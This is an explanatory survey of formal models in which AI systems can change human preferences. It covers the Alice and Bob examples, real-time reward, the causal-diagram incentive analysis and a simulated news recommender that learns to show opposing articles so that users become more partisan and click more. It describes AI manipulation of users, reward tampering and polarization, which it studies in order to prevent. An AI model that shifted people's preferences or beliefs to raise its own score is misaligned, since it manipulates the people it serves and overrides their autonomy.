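# Formal models of human preferences that an AI system can change, and whether measures of power can count that control

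## Fixed and changeable preferences in models of decision

A formal model of decision describes a choice by listing the available actions, what each is likely to lead to, and how much each result is worth. When engineers use such models to design and train AI systems that serve people, the worth of each result represents the person's preferences. Nearly all of these models hold those preferences fixed. But people's preferences change, partly because of AI systems. A news feed affects which topics its readers care about, and a chatbot that someone talks to every day may affect much more. A smaller group of models therefore treats a person's preferences as part of the world that the system's actions can change.

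The first question is what an optimizer (any system that people build or train to push some score as high as possible) does when it can change the preferences behind the score. The second is whether measures of power can capture this kind of control. Several researchers measure an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about, regardless of what it wants. One such measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals. A system that alters what people want, or which options they see, seems to hold power over them. It is less obvious that a measure that counts options can capture this, since a person whose wants have changed may have exactly as many options as before.

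### Markov decision processes

The usual model of sequential choices is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate it in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next, which here is only whether the battery charge is high or low. The robot's actions are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, returning to its base to recharge. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every combination of state and action. After each step, the robot receives a reward, which is always a single number. It gets 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

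Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as symbols, so suppose that a successful search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. Searching on a high battery runs it down to low one time in five, and searching on a low battery empties it half the time. If the battery is low and only the next step counts, waiting is best: it earns 1, against 0 for recharging and an average of −0.5 for searching. If the next three steps count, waiting throughout earns 3, while recharging first and then going out to search earns 3.8 on average. The number of future steps whose reward counts is the horizon, written H. Lengthening it from one step to three changes the best action from waiting to recharging, because recharging earns nothing itself but moves the world into a state where later actions earn more.

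Discounting is a more gradual way to limit how far ahead the reward counts. Instead of cutting the sum off after H steps, one multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every further step of delay, and maximizes the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps from now is weighted at about 39 percent. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic.

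Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The system acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm gradually shifts the policy toward actions that have tended to increase total reward. If recharging when its battery is low brings in more cans over the horizon, successful training will produce a policy that does so, without anyone having to program that rule. The same goes for any other pattern the system can learn from experience, including patterns in how people respond to it.

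### Preferences as part of the state

In the robot's MDP, human wishes appear only in the reward function, where somebody judged that a can is worth 1 and a rescue is worth −3. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes this as typical of reinforcement learning, with preferences written into a fixed reward function that lies outside the state. If the office staff grow tired of a robot under their desks and would now rather it waited by the door, nothing in the model changes, and the policy keeps earning the old rewards.

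In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook chapter that defines the model, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This condition is easy to meet when the reward is for collecting cans. It holds only weakly when the reward comes from a person's clicks, ratings or approval, since the system can influence the person's judgment even though it cannot set it arbitrarily. Sutton and Barto also require the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. By that standard, a person's preferences belong in the state if they can change and the reward depends on them.

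The models in this field therefore add a variable, θ, for the part of a person's mind that determines how they evaluate outcomes. An ordinary transition rule gives the probability of the next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. The new rule gives the probability of the next pair (s′, θ′), given s, θ and a, so one action can change both the world and the person who judges it. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and two of these functions can score the same event differently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model a dynamic-reward MDP and motivates it with a story about a woman named Alice.

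Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Respect for Alice is a reason to follow either instruction, and the assistant has not yet influenced her. Now suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and that in training, soothing her worries about health led to more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. Under the highest-scoring policy, the assistant sets her first request aside and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, but when she made the first request, she might have found this outcome horrifying and the assistant's conduct manipulative.

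Soothing Alice has the same structure as the robot's trip to the charger. It may earn the assistant little at the time, but it puts her in a state in which later actions earn more. For training to produce this behavior, it is enough that the score depends on Alice's reactions, that the assistant's actions affect her later reactions, and that the horizon is long enough to include the later gains, even if influence is not an explicit part of the training.

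Adding θ to the state represents the conflict between the two Alices but does not resolve it. Carroll and colleagues consider treating the problem as an ordinary MDP, with a single reward function that takes θ as an input, but argue that someone still has to decide how θ affects the reward. The most straightforward choice is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that step. By that rule, the assistant did well if Alice's contented months outweigh whatever she disliked along the way. The rule also ignores people's present opinions about what should happen to them once they have changed, which they care about. A person can object now to a future in which someone manipulates them and they are happy about it.

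### Beliefs, moods and basic wants

Alice may stop wanting what she wanted for at least three reasons. She may have learned from new test results that her diet was never the problem, so she still wants to be healthy but draws a different conclusion about fries. She may be hungry and tired at the end of a long day, and by morning will wish the assistant had refused. Or she may have come to care less about her health and more about the pleasure of eating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences separates models in which new beliefs lead to new preferences from models in which a person's basic evaluations change. Kanwal and Tran review findings that passing states such as hunger and arousal alter how patient people are and how they weigh risks. They also cover a more lasting effect, in which people come to value an option more because they chose it, mostly when their preference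 was weak or uncertain to begin with.

The differences matter because they affect whether and how a change can be checked. Someone can check a belief against the facts. A mood passes, and the next day the person can say which request they stand by. A change in basic wants has no comparable check, since the earlier and the later person may both be well informed and calm and still disagree.

Most of the formal models do not separate preferences from beliefs and temporary states such as hunger. Carroll and colleagues explicitly define θ as a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person evaluates what happens. They grant that it is strange to say someone's reward function has changed because they learned a fact, and debatable whether it has changed because they have just eaten breakfast and do not want another. They still include these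 influences in θ because reward learning, the family of methods for inferring what people want from their choices and ratings, does not reliably separate them from preferences. Someone using these methods can infer from people's clicks that they prefer clickbait, or from an unskilled chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose.

Kanwal and Tran do keep beliefs separate, in a second variable b that evolves alongside θ. This is tidier in theory, but neither variable is observable, so the system has to infer both from behavior, feedback and language. Carroll and colleagues point out that separating them also requires the designer to choose an objective that the system cannot increase by giving the person false beliefs. One option is to score each event as the person would judge it if their beliefs were correct.

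Alice's story is unclear on this point. The assistant soothed her health concerns. If those concerns were well founded and she now thinks them exaggerated, the assistant has made her beliefs less accurate, and the objection is the usual one against misleading people. If she knows the risks as well as before but minds them less, the assistant has hidden nothing from her, and it is much harder to say what it did wrong. A model with a single merged θ can represent both cases with the same transition, so a preference shift in a simulation built on such a variable could correspond to either kind of change in a real person.

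### Changing tastes in economics

Economists encountered the problem decades earlier. Carroll and colleagues credit John Harsanyi with the first in-depth treatment, in 1953. Von Weizsäcker's *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) followed with a formal treatment, and his *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) revisited it and generalized its result from two goods to any number. The difficulty, as he described it, is that economists use people's preferences to measure how well an economic system performs, but those preferences change with the system.

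Von Weizsäcker writes a consumer's utility as U(x; q), where x is the basket of goods consumed now and q is a record of past consumption that fades with time. Utilities at different values of q are not comparable, so every comparison has to hold q fixed. This does not always settle which basket is better, because a person used to x may prefer x to y but prefer y to x once used to y. He therefore looks at paths of consumption over time. A moment on a path counts as an improvement if, by the preferences the person has at that moment, the present basket is at least as good as the ones just before it. If preferences are adaptive, meaning that people lean toward whatever they have grown used to, a path of real improvements never leads back to its starting point, and such paths rank all baskets consistently. If people instead tire of what they have, a series of improvements can return to where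 it began.

This shows that outcomes can be judged better or worse even when preferences change, if they change according to a particular rule. It would not reassure the earlier Alice, because a slow drift toward fast food counts as an improvement path if each week's diet is better than the previous week's by her tastes of that week.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued, by contrast, that economists do better to treat tastes as stable. Their main example is a person who enjoys good music more the more of it they hear. On their account, the taste for music never changes. Listening builds skill, which they call consumption capital, and this skill makes each further hour of listening yield more appreciation, so the person listens more. In the terms used above, they add accumulated skill to the state and keep one reward function, the person's utility function.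 They argue that this approach explains more, because economists who appeal to changed tastes stop looking for hidden changes in prices and incomes.

The approach also guarantees a single set of preferences by which to judge outcomes, with consequences some readers will find hard to accept. In Stigler and Becker's model, a person who takes heroin while accurately foreseeing the harm is better off than if someone had prevented it. Carroll and colleagues accept that modeling changing tastes adds complexity, but argue that AI influence on people is too important to leave out. They argue that a designer who ignores it will probably end up with an objective that makes influencing people optimal. In Stigler and Becker's example, and in von Weizsäcker's basic model, the changes come from a person's own consumption. An AI assistant adds a second party, which selects what the person is exposed to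 and whose score depends on what that person comes to want.

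## A two-state model of a person who can be converted

The dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues consists of a set S of world states, a set Θ of preference states, a set A of actions, a joint transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ.

An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has a single member. Θ includes only preference states that could occur under some policy. This keeps the analysis simple, but it leaves out the wiser selves that people may hope to become and never will.

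Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that occur while the person is in a different preference state. The model can therefore represent people's current views on how a system should treat them after they have changed. It cannot directly represent an objection to the change itself, because R_θ depends on the action and the state of the world but not on θ′. A person who objects to the change can only give a low score to the action that would cause it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that reward functions that also score changes of preference might better capture autonomy and the legitimacy of influence.

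### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is a man named Bob. At each step, an AI system either exposes him to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, whatever he was before, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state or leaves him there. The outside world has only one state, so nothing changes except Bob. He scores the system's actions like this:

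| | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them.

No real person can be converted this reliably in a single step, but the ability the example gives the system is real. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans, and its title states the main result. The experiments provide no evidence about the entry of 100 in the table, which assumes that a converted person wants much more of the same.

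Suppose one version of Bob judges the whole H-step interaction. Natural Bob scores doing nothing throughout at 10H and constant influence at −100H. Influenced Bob scores doing nothing at −100H and constant influence at 100H. Each Bob has exactly one best policy, and the two policies are opposites. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under all of its reward functions. Someone then has to decide whose scores count before the question of what the system should do makes sense.

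One answer is the rule already applied to Alice, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ,

with one term for each of the H steps. Bob starts out natural, so he scores the first act of influence at −100. From then on he is a conspiracy theorist and scores every further act of influence at 100. The totals are

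constant influence: −100 + 100(H − 1)

doing nothing: 10H

Over two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and over ten steps they earn 800 and 100. When the number of steps, H, is at least 3, no policy that mixes influence with doing nothing beats constant influence, because each step of delay before the conversion loses 90 points and letting a converted Bob lapse loses even more. These rewards support the paper's main text, in which conversion becomes optimal at three steps, rather than a table in its appendix that lists conversion as optimal at every horizon.

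### Influence measured against doing nothing

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that always does nothing, which they write π_noop. Under π_noop, the person's preferences follow some sequence θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}, or one of several sequences with different probabilities. This distribution is the no-action baseline. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy π* does so:

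P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

In the baseline, Bob stays in the natural state throughout. With a horizon of three steps, the only optimal policy under real-time reward moves him from the natural state to the influenced state after the first step and keeps him there, so real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

The definition is strict in that an objective creates no influence incentive if even one optimal policy leaves the baseline intact. But it counts a broad range of effects as influence, including keeping people as they are when they would otherwise have changed, and side effects. For example, suppose a designer rewarded a system only for acting at random, and its random actions happened to shift people's preferences. This objective would create an influence incentive, but not an instrumental control incentive, which is a narrower concept that requires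 the influence to help raise the score. Carroll and colleagues chose the broad version because they doubt that accidental influence is reliably harmless.

The definition also does not imply that influence is bad. A good tutor or therapist moves people away from how they would have developed alone, and that is the main reason to build many such systems. Kanwal and Tran go further and treat preference influence as neither bad nor avoidable.

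### Why a larger state does not choose the judge

Even when θ is part of the state, the designer must still decide how it affects the reward. Bob begins the conversion step with natural preferences, under which it scores −100, and ends it with influenced preferences, under which it scores 100. Using either number gives a technically valid reward function for the enlarged state. Real-time reward uses the preferences from before the step, so converting Bob is worthwhile only over three or more steps. If the designer used the preferences from after the step, constant influence would earn 100H over H steps, and converting Bob would be worthwhile even over a single step.

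Carroll and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for any rule U that scores a complete history of states, preferences and actions, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. The state of this MDP records the entire history, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals U. The construction works equally well whether U is based on natural Bob's scores or influenced Bob's, so using an ordinary MDP does not settle who should judge. Kanwal and Tran likewise conclude from the model that alignment is underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's changing preferences should count.

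More mathematical detail of the same kind would not help either. The numbers in Bob's table fit equally well a personal trainer that nudges a tired client to exercise, which many people would welcome. The two cases differ in what the actions and preferences mean, and the DR-MDP does not include that information.

### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Some wanted systems to look only one step ahead, so that they could gain nothing from changing people. Others found harmful influence even in systems that look one step ahead, or argued that a longer horizon would remove it. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It gives a system time for influence that takes many steps. It gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial losses. It also includes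 later losses in the system's score, which can make influence no longer worthwhile.

In one constructed example, the system commits at the start either to leaving a person alone or to influencing them at every step. Leaving them alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them earns −10 on each of the first two steps, after which their preferences change. Influence then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step.

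| Horizon | Leave alone | Influence | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | preferences cannot change yet |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | influence is possible but does not pay |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | influence pays |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | influence still pays |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | influence no longer pays |

So a designer who found harmful influence at a horizon of ten steps could remove it by changing the horizon to five or to sixteen. Without knowing the numbers, the designer could not tell whether to shorten or lengthen the horizon, or by how much. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though they do not expect to see anything like it in practice.

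For real-time reward, they prove that a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal under certain conditions. The theorem covers finite, deterministic models with two preference states: θ_A, in which the person starts, and θ_B, which only a particular influence action can bring about. The change must be permanent. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from s and θ:

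r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) · U_RT over h steps, as h → ∞.

Let s₀ be the initial state and s_B the state right after the influence action. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never make the change. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently large H. In words, if the changed person can be more satisfied per step, on average and by their own scores, than the original person could ever be, then a system with a long enough horizon scores highest by making the change.

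The proof works because reaching the influence action takes a limited number of steps and loses a limited amount of reward. After that, the influencing policy gains at least roughly ε more reward per step than competing policies, so its total eventually exceeds all of theirs. A stronger objection from the original person can delay this but not prevent it.

The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system stops. If his conversion were permanent, the two long-run averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply. The direct calculation gives the same result for the original Bob without using the theorem.

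### Clickbait, where looking ahead helps

A recommender system, which chooses what to show a user next, can also do harm by not looking far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues model a user who is more likely to respond to clickbait than to ordinary news, but who becomes disillusioned with the recommendations after seeing clickbait. Suppose that a trusting user gives 10 points for news and 15 for clickbait, and that one clickbait item leaves the user permanently disillusioned, giving only 2 for news and 3 for clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, because it scores higher in both states. Over ten steps it collects 42 points, while a system that only served news would collect 100. Looking two steps ahead is enough to correct the first choice, because news followed by clickbait gives 25 points and two rounds of clickbait give 18.

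Here the horizon is the number of steps the system plans ahead. After each action, it plans again from the new situation. In Bob's calculation, H was the length of the whole interaction, which can lead to different behavior. If the interaction with the news reader ends after two steps, the best plan is to serve clickbait on the last one, because losing the reader's trust no longer matters. If the interaction has no end, a system that plans two steps ahead always replans before it reaches the last step of its plan, so it keeps serving news.

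Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. They warn that longer horizons could also introduce forms of influence that take more time, such as building an addictive habit of use. They say it was still an open empirical question whether recommenders in use actually discover such strategies.

The costs can also take a very long time to appear. *Advantage Amplification* (2019), a paper on reinforcement learning for recommender systems, cites evidence that the quality and number of advertisements slowly change how readily users click, over months. A recommender's effect on such hidden traits can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, and differences in immediate reward are often much larger than the long-term effect of any one recommendation. Adding a second step, as in the example above, would not reveal costs of this kind.

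A designer may not know how far ahead a system effectively optimizes. For example, a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session appears myopic because it compares single choices. But if engineers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version of the recommender, each round improves the policy with respect to the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, this process ends at the same policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. They therefore suggest treating the longest period covered by the system's target as its effective horizon. Inaccurate predictions, changing audiences and later filtering of the recommendations may weaken this effect.

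### Objections to the example

Carroll and colleagues invented Bob's numbers, but they chose values that a reward-learning method could plausibly return if Bob rated every possible step in each preference state. Someone who despises conspiracy theorists might well report a strong wish not to see conspiracy material, perhaps most of all if he became a conspiracy theorist himself. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that such learned values would be accurate. Their examples are meant to prove that an objective can fail, which requires only one coherent case.

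It is still useful to know which numbers the result depends on. Let natural Bob give g for being left alone and lose L from being influenced, and let influenced Bob give G for more influence. Under real-time reward, constant influence beats doing nothing when

−L + G(H − 1) > gH, or H > (L + G)/(G − g), provided that G is larger than g.

With the original values, the threshold is 200/90, or about 2.2, so influencing Bob scores higher when there are three or more steps. If influenced Bob gave a reward of 10 or less, influencing him would never score higher. The incentive to influence people therefore depends on whether they end up more satisfied than they would have been if left alone. The example assumes they do, but only evidence about real people could establish this. The normative ambiguity remains whatever the numbers are, as long as natural Bob prefers to be left alone and influenced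 Bob does not.

Natural Bob could report a larger loss to reflect how strongly he opposes conversion, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 would only delay the point at which influence becomes optimal from the third step to the thirteenth. To prevent influence, he would have to raise his reported loss with the horizon, to more than 8,900 for an interaction of 100 steps. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misstate how strongly they feel to get the result they want. Influenced Bob could also exaggerate, claiming 200 per step to make converting natural Bob optimal again. Natural Bob could then report a still larger loss, and nothing in the model would stop the two from continuing to raise their claims.

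A defender of real-time reward can argue that the system should convert Bob, because he suffers one bad step and then enjoys many good ones. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument relies on two contested assumptions. The first is that one may add up satisfaction over time, and the second is that a point from natural Bob is worth as much as a point from influenced Bob. They accept the first for their analysis but leave the second open.

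Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows how much depends on comparing the two selves' scores. A person gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. After the change, the same person gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both selves would rather the system did nothing, so there is no normative ambiguity. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system overrides a preference that the person holds both before and after the change, because the changed self gives higher scores. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that those scores reflect a much happier life, which would be a reason to favor the change, but they side with the person's autonomy because both selves agree. If the changed self merely rates more generously, that reason disappears, and the designer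 cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanation is correct.

The no-action baseline has a different problem, which is that many systems cannot do nothing. A feed, for example, has to show its posts in some order. In the clickbait model, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as the inactive choice because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably show news by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that the baseline is still useful for theoretical analysis and that other researchers have tried to approximate it. They add that where it is especially hard to define, designers have all the more reason to be careful about influence.

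This seems right, but the choice of baseline can reverse which policy counts as influencing Bob. Suppose his feed would show him conspiracy theories by default. If that feed is the baseline, he becomes a conspiracy theorist without any influence from the system, in the technical sense, while a policy that filters the material out does influence him. Changing the baseline doesn't change the totals under real-time reward, which depend on what the system shows Bob and how he scores it.

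## A news recommender that polarizes its users

Bob's table lists every reward, so anyone can calculate when influencing him yields more reward. The designers of a real recommender rarely have such a table, but they usually know which parts of their system can affect which others. With a causal influence diagram, they can use that knowledge to check whether the system could gain by changing its users.

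### Incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Squares represent decisions, diamonds represent utilities (the quantities the agent maximizes), and circles represent all other variables. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the first variable can directly affect the second. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the first variable's value when it makes the decision.

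*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses a content recommender as an example. In its simplest form, the system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect clicks, which are the system's utility. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not polarizing posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

Posts affect clicks both directly and by changing opinions, and the analysis has to separate these two effects. Suppose that a political feed makes users more partisan, while a nonpolitical feed leaves their opinions alone. Partisan users click on 60 percent of political posts, other users click on 40 percent of them, and everyone clicks on 50 percent of nonpolitical posts. The political feed is then the best choice for getting clicks, at 60 percent versus 50. But a user who saw the political feed while holding the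 opinions they would have had after the nonpolitical one would click only 40 percent of the time, so the political feed gets more clicks only because it changes opinions.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision d,

E[U_{X_d} | π*] ≠ E[U | π*],

given what the agent observes when it decides. U is the utility. U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes the value it would have had under d, while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made. In the example, the two sides are 40 and 60 percent.

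Often the numbers are unknown, but the diagram alone is enough to test whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. The choice of a whole policy can count as that decision, so the result applies more widely than the restriction to one decision suggests.

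Saying that the diagram "admits" an incentive means only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create it. If partisan users clicked on only 40 percent of political posts, like everyone else, the diagram would be the same, but the system would gain nothing from making people partisan. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore warn, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, that a diagram can rule out such goals but can't establish that they are present. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Even when the numbers do create one, a particular system may never learn how to act on it during training.

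### From a recommendation to a later click

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the test to news recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. They start with the usual MDP. The state S₁ is a record of recent recommendations and clicks. The recommender sees this record and makes a recommendation, A₁. The record and the recommendation determine the next state, S₂, and the reward R₁ depends on whether S₂ contains a new click. The immediate route to reward is

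A₁ → S₂ → R₁,

which is what the designers intended: recommend something the user will click on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics. The other clicked because friends appeared in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Something outside the record therefore affects the next state, and the diagram needs a hidden variable for the user's interests and opinions, with an arrow from it to the next state. This variable is a version of θ. What people read can also change their opinions, so the diagram needs an arrow from each recommendation to the next value of θ as well. Together, the two arrows create a new path:

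A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂.

The first recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect whether the user clicks on the second recommendation, and that click earns a reward. By the graphical test, an incentive to control θ is now possible. The recommender does not need to observe or explicitly model θ, since it may be able to learn from the click record which early recommendations lead to more clicks later.

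Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their θ is about as broad as the DR-MDP's. But θ in the DR-MDP determines how the person scores events, while in their model a click always earns one point and θ affects only how likely the click is.

They call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some point, meaning it can change the user's opinions and some such change would raise its expected reward. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect later opinions. Learnability is necessary for exploitation but not sufficient.

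The definition of exploitation includes behavior that few people would object to. For example, the recommender described earlier serves news because clickbait would reduce the reader's trust in it. If clickbait had no effect on trust, the recommender would serve clickbait, so its choice of news counts as exploiting user tampering. A policy meets the definition if it depends on its effect on the user, but someone still has to judge whether that effect is bad.

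### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers differ on whether a recommender tampers with its own reward when it changes the users whose reactions determine that reward. In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, and say that this would be a present-day case of tampering with the reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree.

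The main example in the reward-tampering paper is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designers want diamonds. Two settings determine whether each rock and each diamond earns +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on its tile. A standard reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. By flipping a setting, it changes the rule that converts events into reward. A recommender that polarizes a reader changes how the reader responds, which an MDP represents in its transition probabilities. The reward rule stays the same, since a click is worth one point before and after. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call this transition tampering.

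This classification depends partly on how we draw the model. If the reward were the reader's own judgment of each article, as in the DR-MDP, the same change of opinion would change the reward function. The classification matters in practice because the remedies for reward tampering protect the reward function. The simplest is to have the agent evaluate its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function. This doesn't help with a recommender that is rewarded for clicks, because its reward function stays the same and a polarized reader who clicks more earns it more reward.

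Three more elaborate remedies fail for another reason. In the first, a version of the same idea, the agent also anticipates that its later actions will follow later reward functions. In the second, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and learns about it from what users do. In the third, the agent maximizes the reward function that users would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. All three require what Everitt and colleagues call an uninformative reward function, meaning that the hidden quantities behind the reward must not affect what happens next. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user's opinions do affect what happens next, because they affect clicks, which the state records. Designers could satisfy the requirement by deleting clicks from the state, but then the system could not learn which recommendations work.

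One idea that does carry over is changing the recommender's objective. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of actual clicks. If the model represents the user's original opinions, changing the real opinions no longer affects the reward, and the path through θ disappears. The model must not reflect the effects of earlier recommendations, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

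Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If a user became interested in politics independently of the feed, the recommender would still show them little political news. To update the model safely, designers would need to distinguish changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway. The same difficulty affects penalties on preference shifts and path-specific objectives, which exclude the effects of chosen causal paths from what the system maximizes.

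### The simulation

To find out whether a recommender would actually learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated one that makes 30 recommendations to each user. At each step it picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and it earns one point if the user clicks. A user's θ consists of three click probabilities, one for each source. The simulation has five types of user:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
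|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Left-wing and right-wing users become more partisan when they see articles from the other side. Each time the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the model multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while centrists' click probabilities stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probabilities at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic that anyone would click on every article from their own side. However, the formula in their appendix has a cap of 1.

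Whether polarizing a user increases total clicks depends on the size of that factor, and the only stated constraint is that its average is above 1. Suppose it is always 1.1. A recommender that shows a strong-left user only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them on average, but the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises from 0.4 to the cap. The other 23 recommendations then bring in about 17 clicks, for a total of nearly 18. With a factor of 1.02, showing even one right-wing article would lower the total, because the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles would rise too slowly to make up for the lost clicks.

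The recommender does not know which type of user it faces. Its state contains six counts: how many times it has recommended each source and how many clicks each has received. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. They used the tabular version, which stores a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. Large recommenders trained by reinforcement learning mostly use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network computes the estimates, but that method might have settled on a good, harmless policy even if tampering would have earned more reward. Tabular Q-learning provably converges to the best policy in an MDP. This guarantee does not strictly apply here, because the six counts leave out the order of events, which can also affect what is likely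 to happen next.

After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of an episode on centrist and left-wing articles, and the users' responses indicated their type. In the second quarter, it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom click on. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles to users who had by then become more partisan. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. With centrists, whom it could not change, it kept to the sources they already liked. The same three phases appeared with four types of user absent from its training, including users more extreme than any in the table and users who avoided centrist news.

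This is good but indirect evidence of exploitation. The recommender shows left-wing users right-wing articles mainly after the first quarter, when it has little left to learn about who they are, so identifying the user probably isn't the only reason for showing these articles. A more direct test, suggested by the definition, would be to train a second recommender on users who never harden and compare the two policies.

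Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with the source that has the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned about as much reward. They consider this another reason for concern, because retraining consistently produced the polarizing policy even though a policy without that strategy did about as well. The result could also mean that deliberately polarizing people gained the recommender little. The comparison cannot settle this, because the baseline polarizes people too. About a third of its ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, and it benefits from the hardening they cause.

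### Do real users harden?

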